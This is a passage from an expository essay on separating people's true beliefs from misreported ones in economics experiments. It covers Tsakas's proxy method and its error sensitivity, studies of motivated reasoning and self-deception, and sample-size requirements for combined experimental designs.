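For a proxy with a known probability of 50%, the whole calculation reduces to one formula. With a for the first answer and b for the second, her belief is

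(1 − a)(1 − 2b) / (a − b).

Comparing the result with her bets also gives the factor of 81, and an experimenter can then ask whether that factor is believable. To test for wishful thinking, the experimenter can compare the result with the estimate of an expert who has seen all the information the wife has. If the expert also says 10%, the wife is not thinking wishfully, but comparing the expert's estimate with her ordinary report of 90% would have led the experimenter to conclude that she was.

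### The four conditions

Tsakas requires four things of a proxy.

1. The respondent has no stake in it once she knows the state. If the drug had unpleasant side effects, the wife would care whether her husband had taken it even after he recovered.
2. Some outcome of the proxy leaves her belief where it would have been without it. Here it is the placebo, provided the husband does not recover because he thinks he has had the drug.
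3. The proxy has a known probability, and she accepts it.
4. Her answers differ between the states. If she gives the same answer to both questions, every value of λ fits. (With more than two states, the condition is that her answers for the various states are linearly independent.)

If the first condition holds, the experimenter can check the fourth from the respondent's answers, but has to justify the other three by common sense. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables, where researchers replace an implausible assumption about the variable they care about with a more plausible one about a variable they have chosen. The comparison is fair, and the method shares a well-known weakness of instrumental variables. Results are unstable when the chosen variable is only weakly related to the variable of interest.

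Some proxies don't need a drug trial. Suppose half of all men carry a gene that makes recovery more likely and has no other effect, and the wife doesn't know whether her husband carries it. The same two questions then give her belief directly as λ, because her existing belief already averages over men with and without the gene.

When no suitable proxy exists, the experimenter can make one from forecasts. In one of Tsakas's designs, several doctors predict what will happen to the husband. The experimenter puts a green ball in an urn for each prediction of recovery and a red ball for each prediction of paralysis, then adds equal numbers of green and red balls that represent no prediction. The wife sees a green ball drawn and learns what share of the green balls are real predictions. She then says how likely the drawn ball is to be a real prediction if her husband recovers, and how likely if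 he does not. The same approach works for an election, using a poll that may be genuine or invented.

The wording matters. In the 2022 version of the paper, Tsakas warns against telling the wife that half of the doctors consulted are experts and half are charlatans who guess at random. If experts are right 80% of the time, her correct answers are then 62% if he recovers and 29% if he does not, whatever she believes about his chances. Putting these answers into the formula with a known probability of 50% would give a belief of 50% for everybody. The experimenter must instead tell her that half of the doctors who predicted recovery are experts. If she believes he has a 10% chance of recovering, her correct answers are then 75% and 43%, and the formula gives 10%.

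The two statements sound nearly the same, and many respondents might not notice the difference. A respondent who hears the correct version but reasons as if she had heard the other will answer 62% and 29%, and will appear to believe 50%. If enough people do this, overconfident and underconfident respondents will both look neutral, and an experimenter could mistake their confusion for proof that the bias was only in the reports.

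### How errors carry through

The formula divides by the difference between the two answers, so small mistakes can have large effects. The table shows what an experimenter would infer from various pairs of answers when the known probability is 50%.

| Answer if he recovers | Answer if he stays paralysed | Inferred belief |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 10% |
| 75% | 40% | 14% |
| 80% | 45% | 6% |
| 55% | 45% | 45% |
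| 60% | 45% | 27% |
| 55% | 40% | 60% |
| 55% | 50% | 0% |

With a strong proxy, a five-point error moves the result by about four points. With a weak proxy, an error of the same size can turn 45% into 27%, 60% or zero. If both answers are above 50%, no belief fits them. People often round to the nearest five or ten, so a proxy that separates the two answers by only ten points is useless for measuring one person's belief.

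The method's strength is that it gives people no motive to distort their answers, but the payment also gives them little reason to be so precise. Under the $10 quadratic rule, an error of five points in the first answer costs the wife 2.5 cents if her husband recovers. She gives his recovery a 25% chance, so the expected cost is less than a cent.

Reports also depend on the design of the question. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, finds that it gives people an uninformative default, which affects their answers even when the incentives are sound. Suppose the default is 50% and the wife's answers move a quarter of the way toward it, to 72.5% and 42.5%. The drug trial then gives 14% instead of 10%. With the gene, the same shift makes no difference, because it shrinks both answers' distances from 50% in the same proportion and λ depends only on the ratio of those distances. A proxy like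 the gene, with a known probability of 50%, is therefore safer when the experimenter has a choice.

### People who do not follow Bayes' rule

The calculation assumes that the wife correctly infers her husband's treatment from his health. Many people can't make this kind of inference well even in simple experiments with coloured balls. In the 2022 version, Tsakas proposes a correction based on a standard model in which people give evidence too much or too little weight. If the known probability is 50%, the experimenter needs to estimate only one number, the power to which a person raises the strength of the evidence.

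For the wife, learning that her husband has recovered should make the drug four times as likely as the placebo. Suppose she underreacts, raising the correct odds to the power of one half. Her odds are then the square root of 4, or 2, so she answers 67% instead of 80%. Her other answer becomes 45% instead of 40% for the same reason. The uncorrected formula gives a belief of about 16%, but an experimenter who knows how she underreacts can square her odds and recover 10%. With the gene as the proxy, the uncorrected figure is close, at 23% instead of 25%.

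The experimenter can only learn her power by watching her update in other tasks where the right answer is known. This is expensive. To identify individual biases in judging urns, Gonzalez-Fernandez gave 88 participants 30 tasks each and paid them €15.90 on average. The correction also assumes that people treat evidence about a husband's illness as they treat evidence about coloured balls, which is doubtful. And a person who is confused about the question has no stable power to estimate.

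### People who want to look good

The proxy method was built to deal with state-dependent utility. Whether it also works on people who misreport for the sake of their image depends on the proxy. Tsakas considers a mathematics student who estimates her chance of winning a contest. One possible proxy is a coin toss that decides whether her opponents get extra training. But beating trained opponents is more impressive and losing to them is less embarrassing, so whether she wins or loses, she would prefer that they had been trained, which violates the first condition.

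Tsakas suggests instead telling the respondent that a small sample of opponents did worse than she did, and that this statement is true with probability 50%. He argues that once she knows how she did against everybody, she will not care about the sample. She no longer has to state her own chance of winning, so she has no obvious number to inflate.

But Clara may still enjoy treating a compliment as true. Suppose she believes she has a 50% chance of being in the top half, and that a true compliment would raise this to 80%. Her honest answers are 62% and 29%. If she adds five points to both because she likes to think the compliment is true, the formula gives a belief of 33%, which is lower than her real one. An experimenter who compared this with her ordinary report of 60% would overestimate how much she exaggerates, and might miss real overconfidence in someone who also inflated her answers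 this way. Partisans asked whether a favourable poll is genuine could produce the same error.

Motivated reasoning causes the same problem, because a person who sincerely trusts good news too much will also give high answers to both questions. The method can in principle separate beliefs from the value of money, but it doesn't protect against wishful thinking about the proxy itself.

No published laboratory experiment appears to have tested the proxy method. Tsakas leaves open several practical matters, including biased updating, people who are unsure of their own beliefs, and the difficulty of reasoning about events that may not happen. A sensible first test would use an event whose probability participants already know, such as a 30% chance that a ball is red, and make the prize worth more to them if the ball is red. If participants report 30% under the proxy method but not under the binarized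 rule, the method would be worth trying on beliefs about politics or ability.

### When the belief itself is worth something

The remedies above treat a belief as fixed and address what else affects the report. But people who reason wishfully value the belief itself, and *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences* (Salonia, 2025) shows how their choices could reveal that value. The theory uses choices made before information arrives, when people can decide both what to learn and which options to keep open. If those choices satisfy certain conditions, an analyst can work out a person's starting belief, how much she values particular beliefs, and how far she will distort new evidence.

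Salonia sketches an experiment in which a donor divides 10 units of money with a stranger, but only part of what she gives will arrive. The donor enjoys thinking that her gift does good. In the example, her best gift is 10 − 1/e, where e is the share she expects to arrive. If she expects half to arrive, she gives 8. If she talks herself into believing that all of it will arrive, she gives 9, which is too much by her own earlier judgment.

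Before a donor sees any information, the experimenter offers her a chance to commit to how much she will give after each possible message. A donor who wants to see the message but also wants to commit expects to misread it. This would be useful evidence of motivated reasoning, because someone who only misreports her beliefs will still know what she believes when she decides how much to give, so she has no reason to commit.

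The method detects only people who foresee their own self-deception. Salonia cites evidence that most people whose plans change over time at least partly foresee this, but someone who fools herself completely would see no need to commit. A donor might also fix her gifts early just to be done with the decision, so the experiment would need a comparison group whose messages are about something they have no wish to believe.

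## Changing the motive while keeping the question the same

An experimenter can also keep the question, the evidence and the payment the same, and change only how much participants want a particular answer. Suppose the experimenter gives a randomly chosen group of quiz-takers a stronger reason to think well of themselves, and they report higher chances of being in the top half than the other quiz-takers do. Differences in knowledge can't explain this, because the groups were chosen at random. The result supports motivated reasoning, provided the change did not also give people a stronger reason to say something they don't believe. Many changes do, such as telling participants that the quiz measures intelligence, which makes it more pleasant to claim a good score as well as to believe in one.

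### Good news and bad news

Researchers usually start by comparing responses to good and bad news. People take an intelligence test, report how likely they think it is that they did well, receive a message that is informative but not conclusive, and report again. *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (Eil and Rao, 2011) and *Managing Self-Confidence* (Möbius, Niederle and colleagues, 2022) both found that good news moved reports more than equally strong bad news, but most later experiments by economists did not find this difference.

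Constant exaggeration has little effect on this comparison. Clara adds ten points both before and after the message, so the change in her report is close to the change in her belief. But someone who privately accepted the bad message without admitting it would look the same as someone who had explained it away. Also, people who receive good news have done better on average, so they may reason differently from people who receive bad news.

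Psychologists get much more consistent results. *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution* (Drobner, 2020) lists 15 psychology and neuroscience studies, 14 of which found that participants responded more to good news than to bad. Participants in these studies typically estimate their chance of an event such as cancer or burglary, see the average rate for similar people, and estimate again. Nobody pays them for accuracy, and the truth may not emerge for decades, so there is no penalty for an optimistic answer. Korn and colleagues found no such asymmetry among people with clinical depression, who may have less desire to believe good things about themselves or to say them.

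Several economists have compared how people respond to news about their ability and to news about something neutral. But people usually start with vague beliefs about their own intelligence and precise ones about an urn of coloured balls, so ordinary errors, such as neglecting earlier evidence, can affect the two tasks differently.

In *Belief updating*, Barron (2021) removed pride as a motive, left only money at stake, and found no asymmetry in how people responded to good and bad news. Qiao's participants leaned toward the urn that paid more, but by less than two points. So a financial interest in one answer seems to be a weak motive, at least with the sums used in laboratories. Financial news gives people little to boast about and little to feel proud of, so Barron's result doesn't show whether pride distorts people's beliefs or only their reports.

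### Whether the truth will come out

Drobner's own experiment changed whether participants expected to learn their rank. In Munich, 200 people solved 15 intelligence-test-style puzzles, then reported their chances of holding each rank in a group of four. Drobner told half of them that they would learn their rank at the end of the session, and the other half that they never would. Everyone then found out whether they had beaten one randomly chosen member of their group, and reported their chances again. Drobner rewarded accuracy throughout using the matching probabilities method, with a €2 prize.

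For each person, Drobner compared the change in expected rank with the change that Bayes' rule required. In the table, 1 means that beliefs moved one rank further for every extra rank of change required, and 0 means that the required change made no difference to how far they moved. The lower two rows come from Batmanov and Grigoryeva's (2023) reanalysis in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*.

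| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Rank stays hidden | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Rank revealed at the end | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Rank stays hidden, without people who gave impossible answers | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Rank revealed, without people who gave impossible answers | 1.11 | 1.05 |

People followed Bayes' rule much more closely after good news than after bad news when the truth would stay hidden, but there was little difference when it would be revealed.

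People whose rank would stay hidden did respond to bad news, despite the 0.08. Drobner's averages and regressions together imply that they moved by about 0.37 of a rank after good news and 0.36 after bad news, when Bayes' rule required about 0.50 and 0.58. But how far each person moved after bad news had little to do with how far Bayes' rule required them to move. The group's final beliefs were not significantly more optimistic than the Bayesian ones. The contrast between the two groups is also less certain than the table suggests. The asymmetry was 0.70 larger in the hidden group, with a standard error of about 0.39, which falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

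Batmanov and Grigoryeva reproduced all of Drobner's results, then checked whether participants had understood the message. A loss to another group member rules out first place, and a win rules out last. Yet 87 of the 200 participants gave some probability to the rank their message had ruled out. Without them, the asymmetry in the hidden group is no longer statistically clear, though only 59 people remain in that group.

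The reanalysis may have removed the people Drobner was looking for, since giving yourself a chance of first place after a defeat could itself be wishful thinking. But after bad news, 25 of 50 people made this mistake when their rank would stay hidden, and 23 of 50 made it when it would be revealed. That looks more like confusion than like wishful thinking that depends on the rank staying hidden.

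### Fear of being shown wrong

Drobner's explanation is that people who expect to learn the truth soon can't enjoy an inflated belief, so they don't form one. In support, Drobner cites findings that voters become less hopeful about their candidates as election day approaches, and that people expect worse medical results when they will get them soon.

Expecting to learn the truth also changes the reason to misreport. Saying you did well is pleasant if nothing will contradict you, but embarrassing if your real rank appears a few minutes later. Ewers and Zimmermann's participants boasted less when the others in the room were about to hear the truth. Drobner's participants could likewise have held accurate beliefs throughout and toned down their answers only when they expected to see the truth.

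The data rule out the simplest version of this. Clara gave her first report before she knew whether the truth would come out. If she dropped her exaggeration on learning that it would, her second report would be lower whether the news was good or bad. But the two groups responded similarly to good news and differed, if at all, only after bad news. Compared with the Bayesian answers, final beliefs in the hidden group were only about 0.04 of a rank more optimistic than in the other group. Drobner also had everyone's scores, so participants who worried about the experimenter's opinion had much the same reason to worry in either group.

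A narrower version of the misreporting explanation is still possible. Some people may privately accept bad news but prefer not to write it down unless they will soon have to face it anyway. The experiment cannot distinguish these people from those who never accepted the news.

State-dependent utility predicts the opposite of what Drobner found. Beth can hold her celebration dinner only if she learns that she did well, so she should exaggerate more when she expects to find out how she did.

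In *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution* (Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy, 2025), participants received imperfect feedback on an intelligence-related task and were certain to learn their true rank four weeks later. They still gave unfavourable feedback less weight than favourable feedback. This is some evidence against fear of being shown wrong as the explanation, although people may not worry much about embarrassment a month away. Drobner's explanation also predicts this result if four weeks is long enough to enjoy a flattering belief.

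An experimenter could separate the two explanations by promising to delete participants' answers before showing them their rank. Participants would still expect learning their rank to spoil a flattering belief, but they would have no inflated answer on record to be embarrassed about.

### Making the test matter more

Drobner and Goerg (2021), in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, varied how much an intelligence test seemed to matter. Their 419 participants took the test and reported their chance of being in the top half. Half of them, chosen at random, then read an article linking intelligence scores to income and health, while the others read one arguing that such tests do not measure intelligence properly. Everyone then received two messages about their result, each right two-thirds of the time, and reported their chance again after each message. Drobner and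 Goerg told them they would never learn whether they were in the top half.

People who had read that the tests matter ended up about 5% more optimistic than the others. They reacted almost twice as strongly to good messages as to bad ones, while the other group reacted about equally to both. Honest inference does not explain the difference, because both groups had the same kind of evidence about their rank and the articles told them nothing about it. The explanation in the example of Beth's dinner does not work either, because nobody would find out whether there was anything to celebrate.

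The reason to misreport is a more serious problem, and Drobner and Goerg's own model shows why. Let m be the belief that the evidence supports, k the belief a person adopts, and M the prize for accuracy. She chooses k to maximize

αk + ½(1 + 2km − k²)M − β(m − k)²,

where α is how much she enjoys a flattering belief and β is the mental cost of distorting it. The middle term is what she expects to earn if she reports k truthfully. Her best choice is

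k = m + α/(M + 2β).

Under the same payment rule, Clara believes m and reports

r = m + n/M,

where n is her taste for giving a high number. An article that makes intelligence seem important should raise α, but it should raise n as well, and the experimenter will see the same increase in reports.

Suppose Clara believes 50% and at first reports 50%. The article then makes a high number attractive enough for her to add five points to whatever she believes. After a good message, her belief rises to 67% and she reports 72%. After a bad one, it falls to 33% and she reports 38%. Her report rises by 22 points or falls by 12, so she too appears to react almost twice as strongly to good news, even though she applied Bayes' rule correctly.

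The second message offers a partial check. Clara's previous report already includes her five points, so her next change should match an honest Bayesian's. Someone who distorts each message as it arrives should show the asymmetry again.

Participants also had other ways to protect their pride. The more bad messages they received, the less important they rated the test for success in their studies and work, and the less effort they said they had put into it. In Drobner's earlier experiment, good news raised the ratings of importance, but the effect was clear only when the truth would stay hidden. Nobody paid participants for accurate ratings, so they could make excuses without losing money. Some may also have been reasoning sensibly, since a student who gets good marks but learns that she probably did badly on a puzzle test has some reason to doubt that such tests predict good marks.

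### What people remember a month later

Zimmermann (2019), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, changed the time between the feedback and the question. Participants solved ten puzzles from an intelligence test and reported their chance of being in the upper half of a group of ten. They then learned whether they ranked above or below each of three randomly chosen members, and had to repeat this feedback on the next screen. Some reported their chances again immediately, some after 15 minutes, and others a month later. Everyone had signed up for two sessions in advance, so willingness to come back did not determine who was in the month-later group.

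Zimmermann found that soon after feedback, people revised their beliefs in the right direction by similar amounts whether the feedback was good or bad. After a month, the effect of good feedback was still there, but most of the effect of bad feedback had faded. Ordinary forgetting does not explain this well, because it should also have pulled people who got good feedback back toward their original beliefs.

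Zimmermann then asked other participants to recall the feedback and paid them for accuracy. They remembered bad feedback less accurately than good. This is harder to attribute to misreporting than a flattering probability is. Under the usual scoring rules, a small exaggeration barely lowers the expected payment, but someone who remembers losing to all three group members and says otherwise gives up the payment for a correct answer. State-dependent utility doesn't matter either, because the payment depends on what she was told, not on how she did.

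The timing also counts against misreporting. If Clara were misreporting, she could have given a flattering number straight after the feedback instead of waiting a month. A critic could reply that it is awkward to contradict feedback you have just typed in, but a month later you can claim to have forgotten it.

Selective recall could also come from honest guessing. Suppose 40% of people forget their feedback and all of them guess that it was good, because they usually do well on tests. Recall will be 100% accurate after good feedback and 60% accurate after bad, even though nobody's wishes have affected their memory. However, Zimmermann found that people who got bad feedback seemed to suppress memories of the test more generally, which guessing about the feedback does not explain.

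Two further treatments involved incentives. In one, a much larger payment for correct answers improved people's recall of bad feedback. Zimmermann concludes that they had suppressed the memory but not erased it. But the same result would appear if they had remembered all along and admitted it only for the larger payment, so this treatment does little to rule out misreporting.

The other treatment is more useful. Right after the feedback, Zimmermann told participants that they would have to estimate their rank again in a month and that their earnings would depend on accuracy. Bad feedback then had a significantly larger effect on their later beliefs. The announcement should not change Clara's answer, because her gains and losses from exaggerating at the second session would be the same whether or not she expected the question. It should matter to people who would otherwise have let themselves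 forget the bad news. The announcement may also have drawn more attention to the payment, which could have made Clara exaggerate a little less.

In a four-week experiment reported in *Motivated Procrastination* (2024), Cordes and colleagues gave people a tedious task of unknown length and randomly varied how much room they had for motivated reasoning. Those with more room became more optimistic about the work ahead and put more of it off. Someone who knows that a task is long but says it is short has no reason to postpone it, so misreporting is a poor explanation for the delay. Cordes and colleagues attribute the optimism to selective memory. In their study of delayed feedback, they found selective memory among people who considered the task relevant to their self-image, but they did not randomly assign that attitude.

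Studies of delayed beliefs have produced mixed results. In *A (dynamic) investigation of stereotypes, belief‐updating, and behavior*, Coffman, Ugalde Araya and Zafar gave people feedback on verbal and mathematical tasks and questioned them again a week later. Differences in confidence between men and women persisted, especially among people who had received negative feedback, but motivated reasoning did not explain the results well.

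### Confidence before persuading others

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested the biologist Robert Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves to deceive others more convincingly. In Munich, 288 people took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could later earn €15 by persuading interviewers, face to face, that they had finished in the top two of their group. Before the interviews, all participants privately reported how likely they thought it was that they had finished in the top two, with a €3 prize for accuracy.

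People who expected to persuade others reported 62.0% on average, and the rest reported 57.8%. This difference was only just statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if one member of the comparison group, who reported 5%, is excluded. In a second experiment with 400 people, the averages were 60.8% and 54.4%. The published version of *Deception and Self-Deception* covers both experiments, and the effect is statistically clear when they are combined.

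The interviewers never saw the private reports, so exaggerating in them could not help anyone win the €15. But expecting the interviews might still have given people a reason to exaggerate privately, since someone who plans to tell the interviewers 80% may not want the experimenter to have a record of her saying 60%. Overstating one's belief by four points costs about a quarter of a cent on average under these rules, so even a slight wish to look consistent would outweigh that loss. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested for such a wish in the second experiment and found no evidence of it.

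State-dependent utility would probably work in the other direction, as it did for the quiz-taker with a scholarship at stake, because people who did well are more likely to win the €15.

The interviews provide better evidence that the private reports reflected beliefs. Beforehand, each contestant received a message about their result that was right three-quarters of the time, so chance made some contestants more confident and others less. At the interview, they could say only one sentence, stating their chance of being in the top two. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimates by about 0.3 points. About nine-tenths of this effect remained when the researchers controlled for the number that contestants stated aloud. It is hard to see how the private reports would have come across in people's faces or voices if they had been just another claim.

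In a third of the sessions, interviewers received a short lesson in detecting lies, and contestants' confidence had no clear effect on these interviewers. An error in assigning the messages makes those sessions hard to interpret.

*Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2020) also found that people who expected to persuade others overestimated their performance more. When they could look for information about their performance, they searched in ways likely to produce flattering feedback. But the experimenters rewarded some people for accurate beliefs and others for persuading, so what people lost by misreporting may have changed along with the motive. The biased searching is harder to explain as misreporting, although someone preparing a sales pitch might collect favourable facts without believing that they tell the whole story.

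*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions, where organizers randomly assign the side each debater must argue. Debaters shifted their factual beliefs toward their assigned side and became more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of hearing both sides' arguments and under a tenfold increase in the payment for accuracy. If debaters had been exaggerating as Clara does, that increase should have cut a ten-point exaggeration to one point.

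This is some of the strongest evidence against deliberate misreporting, but it does not show that debaters wanted to believe their side. They had just spent their preparation time looking for arguments in its favour. Like the students who played plaintiffs and defendants in Babcock and colleagues' experiment, they may have sincerely judged the question from one-sided evidence.

### Motives that had no effect

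Thaler had found that partisans trust news sources that favour their party. In later work, he tested questions where one answer was simply happier news, and found that good news alone does not trigger motivated reasoning. A theory of motivated reasoning therefore has to explain why people distort beliefs about themselves or their party but accept unwelcome facts about the wider world.

Misreporting could explain the same contrast. Saying that you are clever or that your party governs well makes you or your party look good, but saying that the world is in good shape does neither. Thaler's null result therefore narrows down the motive but does not show whether that motive affects beliefs or only reports.

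Burro and Castagnetti (2024), in *The ego is no fool*, looked for motivated beliefs in strategic interactions, where people's earnings depend on one another's choices, and found none. Bénabou and Tirole would expect less distortion where mistaken beliefs do more harm, and people who overrate themselves against an opponent can lose money. By contrast, extra confidence could earn money for the people who prepared to persuade interviewers. A social setting may therefore encourage or discourage overconfidence, depending on how overconfidence affects earnings.

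### A real fact and the same fact as a hypothetical

Lilley and Wheaton compare people's answers about a real fact with their answers about the same fact posed as a hypothetical. Suppose a Republican reads that crime rose 10% under a Republican president and judges whether the president's policies were to blame. Another Republican judges the same figures for an imaginary leader. Both can draw on what they know about crime and government, but only the first has a party to defend. If the first is much more forgiving, a general belief that leaders have little influence over crime cannot explain the difference.

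The real version also reminds respondents of what they have read about that president, and some of it may be good evidence. An experimenter can reduce this problem by choosing an obscure fact or by giving both groups the same background information.

Replacing a real leader with an imaginary one removes the reason to misreport along with the motive to believe. Excusing an imaginary leader does nothing for the Republican Party, so neither someone who enjoys cheering for the party nor someone who wants to think well of it has a reason to shade her answer. A gap between answers to the real and hypothetical versions therefore shows that people's loyalties affected their answers, but not whether they believed what they said.

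## Combining the tests in one experiment

Making a single change to an experiment, such as asking about a hypothetical fact instead of a real one, usually leaves more than one possible explanation. Making several changes to the same question can better distinguish between the explanations, because each predicts a different combination of results.

### Four quiz-takers who report 60%

In this design, people take a general-knowledge quiz and estimate their chance of having scored in the top half of an earlier group. The experimenter randomly assigns each person to one of four groups.

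- The ordinary group reports its chances under the $10 quadratic rule.
- The high-stakes group answers the same question, but the question is twice as likely to count for payment.
- The proxy group hears that a grader who read one page of their quiz may have placed them in the top half. There is a 50% chance that the prediction is real and a 50% chance that it is a blank. Participants say how likely it is to be real if they did finish in the top half, and how likely if they did not, and the experimenter works out their beliefs from the two answers.
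- Bystanders skip the quiz. Each receives everything that one quiz-taker knew about her own performance, and estimates her chances for the same payment.

Ann's evidence supports 50%, but she has talked herself into believing 60%. Beth and Clara both believe 50%, but Beth still has her dinner to pay for and Clara still likes a high number. Emma knows that the quiz covered subjects she has studied, and her evidence supports 60%.

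| | Ordinary report | Doubled stakes | Proxy method | Bystander with her evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (motivated reasoning) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Beth (state-dependent utility) | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Clara (misreporting) | 60% | 55% | Uncertain | 50% |
| Emma (uncounted evidence) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Clara's proxy result is 50% if she answers both questions honestly, but 33% if she adds five points to each answer. Ann's row may also be wrong, because higher stakes might make her reason less wishfully, and then her results would look like Clara's.

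Emma's row depends on what the bystander learns. If nobody tells him which subjects she studied, he will say 50%, and Emma will look like Ann. But the experimenter shouldn't let quiz-takers write their own summaries, because on Kunda's account someone in Ann's position would sincerely list the flattering facts and forget the others. A fixed questionnaire is safer, such as one covering school results, subjects studied, and the number of questions left blank. It will still miss some things, such as how sure the quiz-taker felt about each answer, and any effect these have on her belief will count as wishful thinking.

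### Dividing a ten-point gap

Each participant answers in only one group, so the experimenter can't tell whether any one of them is an Ann or a Beth. The group averages can still show how much each explanation contributes. Suppose the averages are as follows, against a benchmark of 50%.

| Group | Average |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% |
| High stakes | 58% |
| Proxy | 53% |
| Bystanders | 51% |

Doubling the stakes should halve any deliberate exaggeration. It cuts the gap from ten points to eight, so misreporting accounts for four points at the ordinary stakes. The proxy average is 53%, seven points below the ordinary average. Misreporting explains four of those seven points, and the experimenter attributes the other three to state-dependent utility. Bystanders with the full evidence say 51%, so uncounted evidence explains one point. That leaves two points, between 51% and 53%, for motivated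 reasoning.

Uncounted evidence can raise the average belief here only because participants compare themselves with an earlier group, which may have been slightly weaker. If participants were ranked against one another, their honest beliefs should average 50%.

The calculation assumes that the groups are separate and similar, that the effects are roughly additive, and that people settle on a belief before they learn the stakes. It also assumes that people like Clara answer the proxy questions honestly.

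Suppose people had not settled on a belief, and half of the two-point fall came from participants like Ann, who thought again when more money was at stake. Deliberate exaggeration then fell by only one point, so it accounts for two points at ordinary stakes rather than four. State-dependent utility accounts for the other five of the seven points that the proxy removes. The estimate for motivated reasoning at ordinary stakes is still two points, because it comes from comparing the proxy group with the bystanders.

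Higher stakes can also raise reports. Burdea and Woon found that people paid a flat fee were more likely to answer exactly 50% than people paid for accuracy, probably because some of them had not thought about the question. If a tenth of the quiz-takers would say 50% without thinking but 60% after thought, the higher stakes would add a point to the average. The experimenter would see a fall of one point instead of two, and would estimate misreporting at two points instead of four.

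The effects do not add up exactly either. Someone with both Beth's dinner and Clara's taste for a high number would report 68%, not the 70% that adding the two effects would give. Benoît and colleagues' model of betting on oneself has a similar interaction. Under their new method, the pleasure of winning through one's own performance makes an accurate report more valuable and exaggeration less attractive. If their students believed 50% on average, exaggeration added 5.3 points under the usual method and 4.5 under the new one. About 0.8 of the 9.7 points between the two methods then came from exaggeration rather than a preference for betting on oneself. Errors of that size are tolerable when the gap is 14 points, but not when the experimenter is trying to interpret the last two points.

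The assumption about Clara matters most. If 40% of participants are like her, they produce the four points of misreporting. If they also add five points to both of their proxy answers, the proxy average falls by about seven points, to 46%. The experimenter would then attribute ten points to state-dependent utility and conclude that quiz-takers are five points too modest. The experimenter can check for this by doubling the stakes for half of the proxy group. If people are inflating their answers, higher stakes should reduce the inflation and raise the belief calculated from those answers.

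### How many people the design needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × (s / d)²

people, where s is the standard deviation of their reports and d is the difference. In Benoît and colleagues' experiment, about 270 students reported an average of 54.5% under the new method, which differed from 50% with a p-value of 0.0054. Those figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 27 points.

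| Difference between two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 115 |
| 5 points | 460 |
| 2 points | 2,860 |
| 1 point | 11,400 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people, so a study that can easily detect the whole gap may be far too small to explain it. In the stakes test, the experimenter also doubles the observed fall to estimate misreporting, which doubles the margin of error. With 2,860 people in each group and a fall of two points, misreporting could plausibly account for between one and seven points.

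The proxy group needs even more people. Suppose a real prediction would raise a 50% belief to 80%. Someone with a 50% belief should give proxy answers of 62% and 29%, and someone with a 60% belief should give 59% and 26%. A ten-point difference in belief changes each answer by only three points. If proxy answers vary as much as ordinary reports, the experimenter would need nearly 14,000 people in each group to detect a two-point difference between the proxy group and the bystanders. If the proxy answers have a standard deviation of only ten points, about 3,100 people in each group would be enough.

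The experimenter should apply the formula to the group's average answers, because one person's answers can give absurd results. But averaging adds its own error. If half the group believes 30% and the other half 70%, the formula gives 48% instead of 50%, an error as large as the motivated reasoning in the example.

Few studies are close to this size. Burdea and Woon planned for about 150 people per payment method, enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. If reports varied as much as those of the students in Benoît and colleagues' study, half a standard deviation would be 13.5 points, more than the entire gap in the quiz example. Gao plans four groups of 200, enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between all employers and all workers. To detect whether a larger gain widens that difference, the increase would have to be about 0.4 standard deviations.

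An experimenter with a few hundred participants should therefore choose one comparison. If the main worry is that people are showing off, doubling or quadrupling the stakes is more useful than running all four groups with few people in each. Quadrupling the stakes would remove three-quarters of Clara's exaggeration, while doubling them would remove half, and the larger fall can be detected with fewer than half as many people.

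### Asking the same person twice

Asking each person under both conditions reduces the number of people needed, because people who always give high answers do so in both. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, cite an earlier estimate that detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes around 1,000 people if a survey asks its question only after the treatment, and 200 to 600 if it also asks beforehand.

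Jordan and colleagues tested how much asking people twice changes the measured effect. They ran six experiments on each of three samples, with 13,163 Americans in all, and randomly varied whether people answered once or twice. The effect was smaller when people answered twice in 16 of the 18 comparisons, typically by about a fifth. They still recommend asking twice in most studies, because the gain in precision outweighs a bias of that size.

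The stakes test is probably an exception. Jordan and colleagues studied opinions on matters such as foreign aid, which people can change without embarrassment. But if Clara says 60% and then 55% a minute later because more money is at stake, she has practically admitted that she exaggerated. To avoid that, she may well repeat 60%, and the experimenter would mistake her for Ann.

In *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, List (2025) sets out three extra requirements for experiments that compare people with themselves. Everyone must stay to the end, nothing else that affects the answers may change between conditions, and the first condition must not influence answers in the second. The last requirement is usually the hardest to meet. In an experiment by Gneezy that List describes, people judged a car salesman's lie that would cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000. Among those who saw only the $250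 lie, 36% called it very unfair, compared with 18% of those who saw both lies.

Asking twice works better when the answers don't reflect on the person and the task can be repeated. Qiao's participants judged the same nine urn problems three times when both urns paid the same and three times when one paid more, with the two blocks in random order. The repeated judgments helped to detect a very small average shift. A quiz can't be repeated in the same way, because participants have already seen the questions after the first attempt.

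Measuring beliefs twice may also work if the second measurement doesn't look like a repeat of the first. In *Fooling Myself or Fooling Observers?* (Andreoni and Sanchez, 2020), people played a trust game and stated their beliefs about their opponent's actions. They then did another task designed to reveal what they really believed. People who had chosen selfishly gave false accounts of their opponent's kindness, but the second task revealed significantly more accurate beliefs. This is good evidence of misreporting, because the same people appear to have held the more accurate beliefs all along. Some may have reconsidered between the tasks, though, and a group that did the second task first would help rule that out.

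For the quiz, it is better to vary the stakes, the proxy and the bystanders between separate groups. The experimenter can regain some precision by adjusting for quiz scores, education and numerical skill in the analysis.

### The order of tasks

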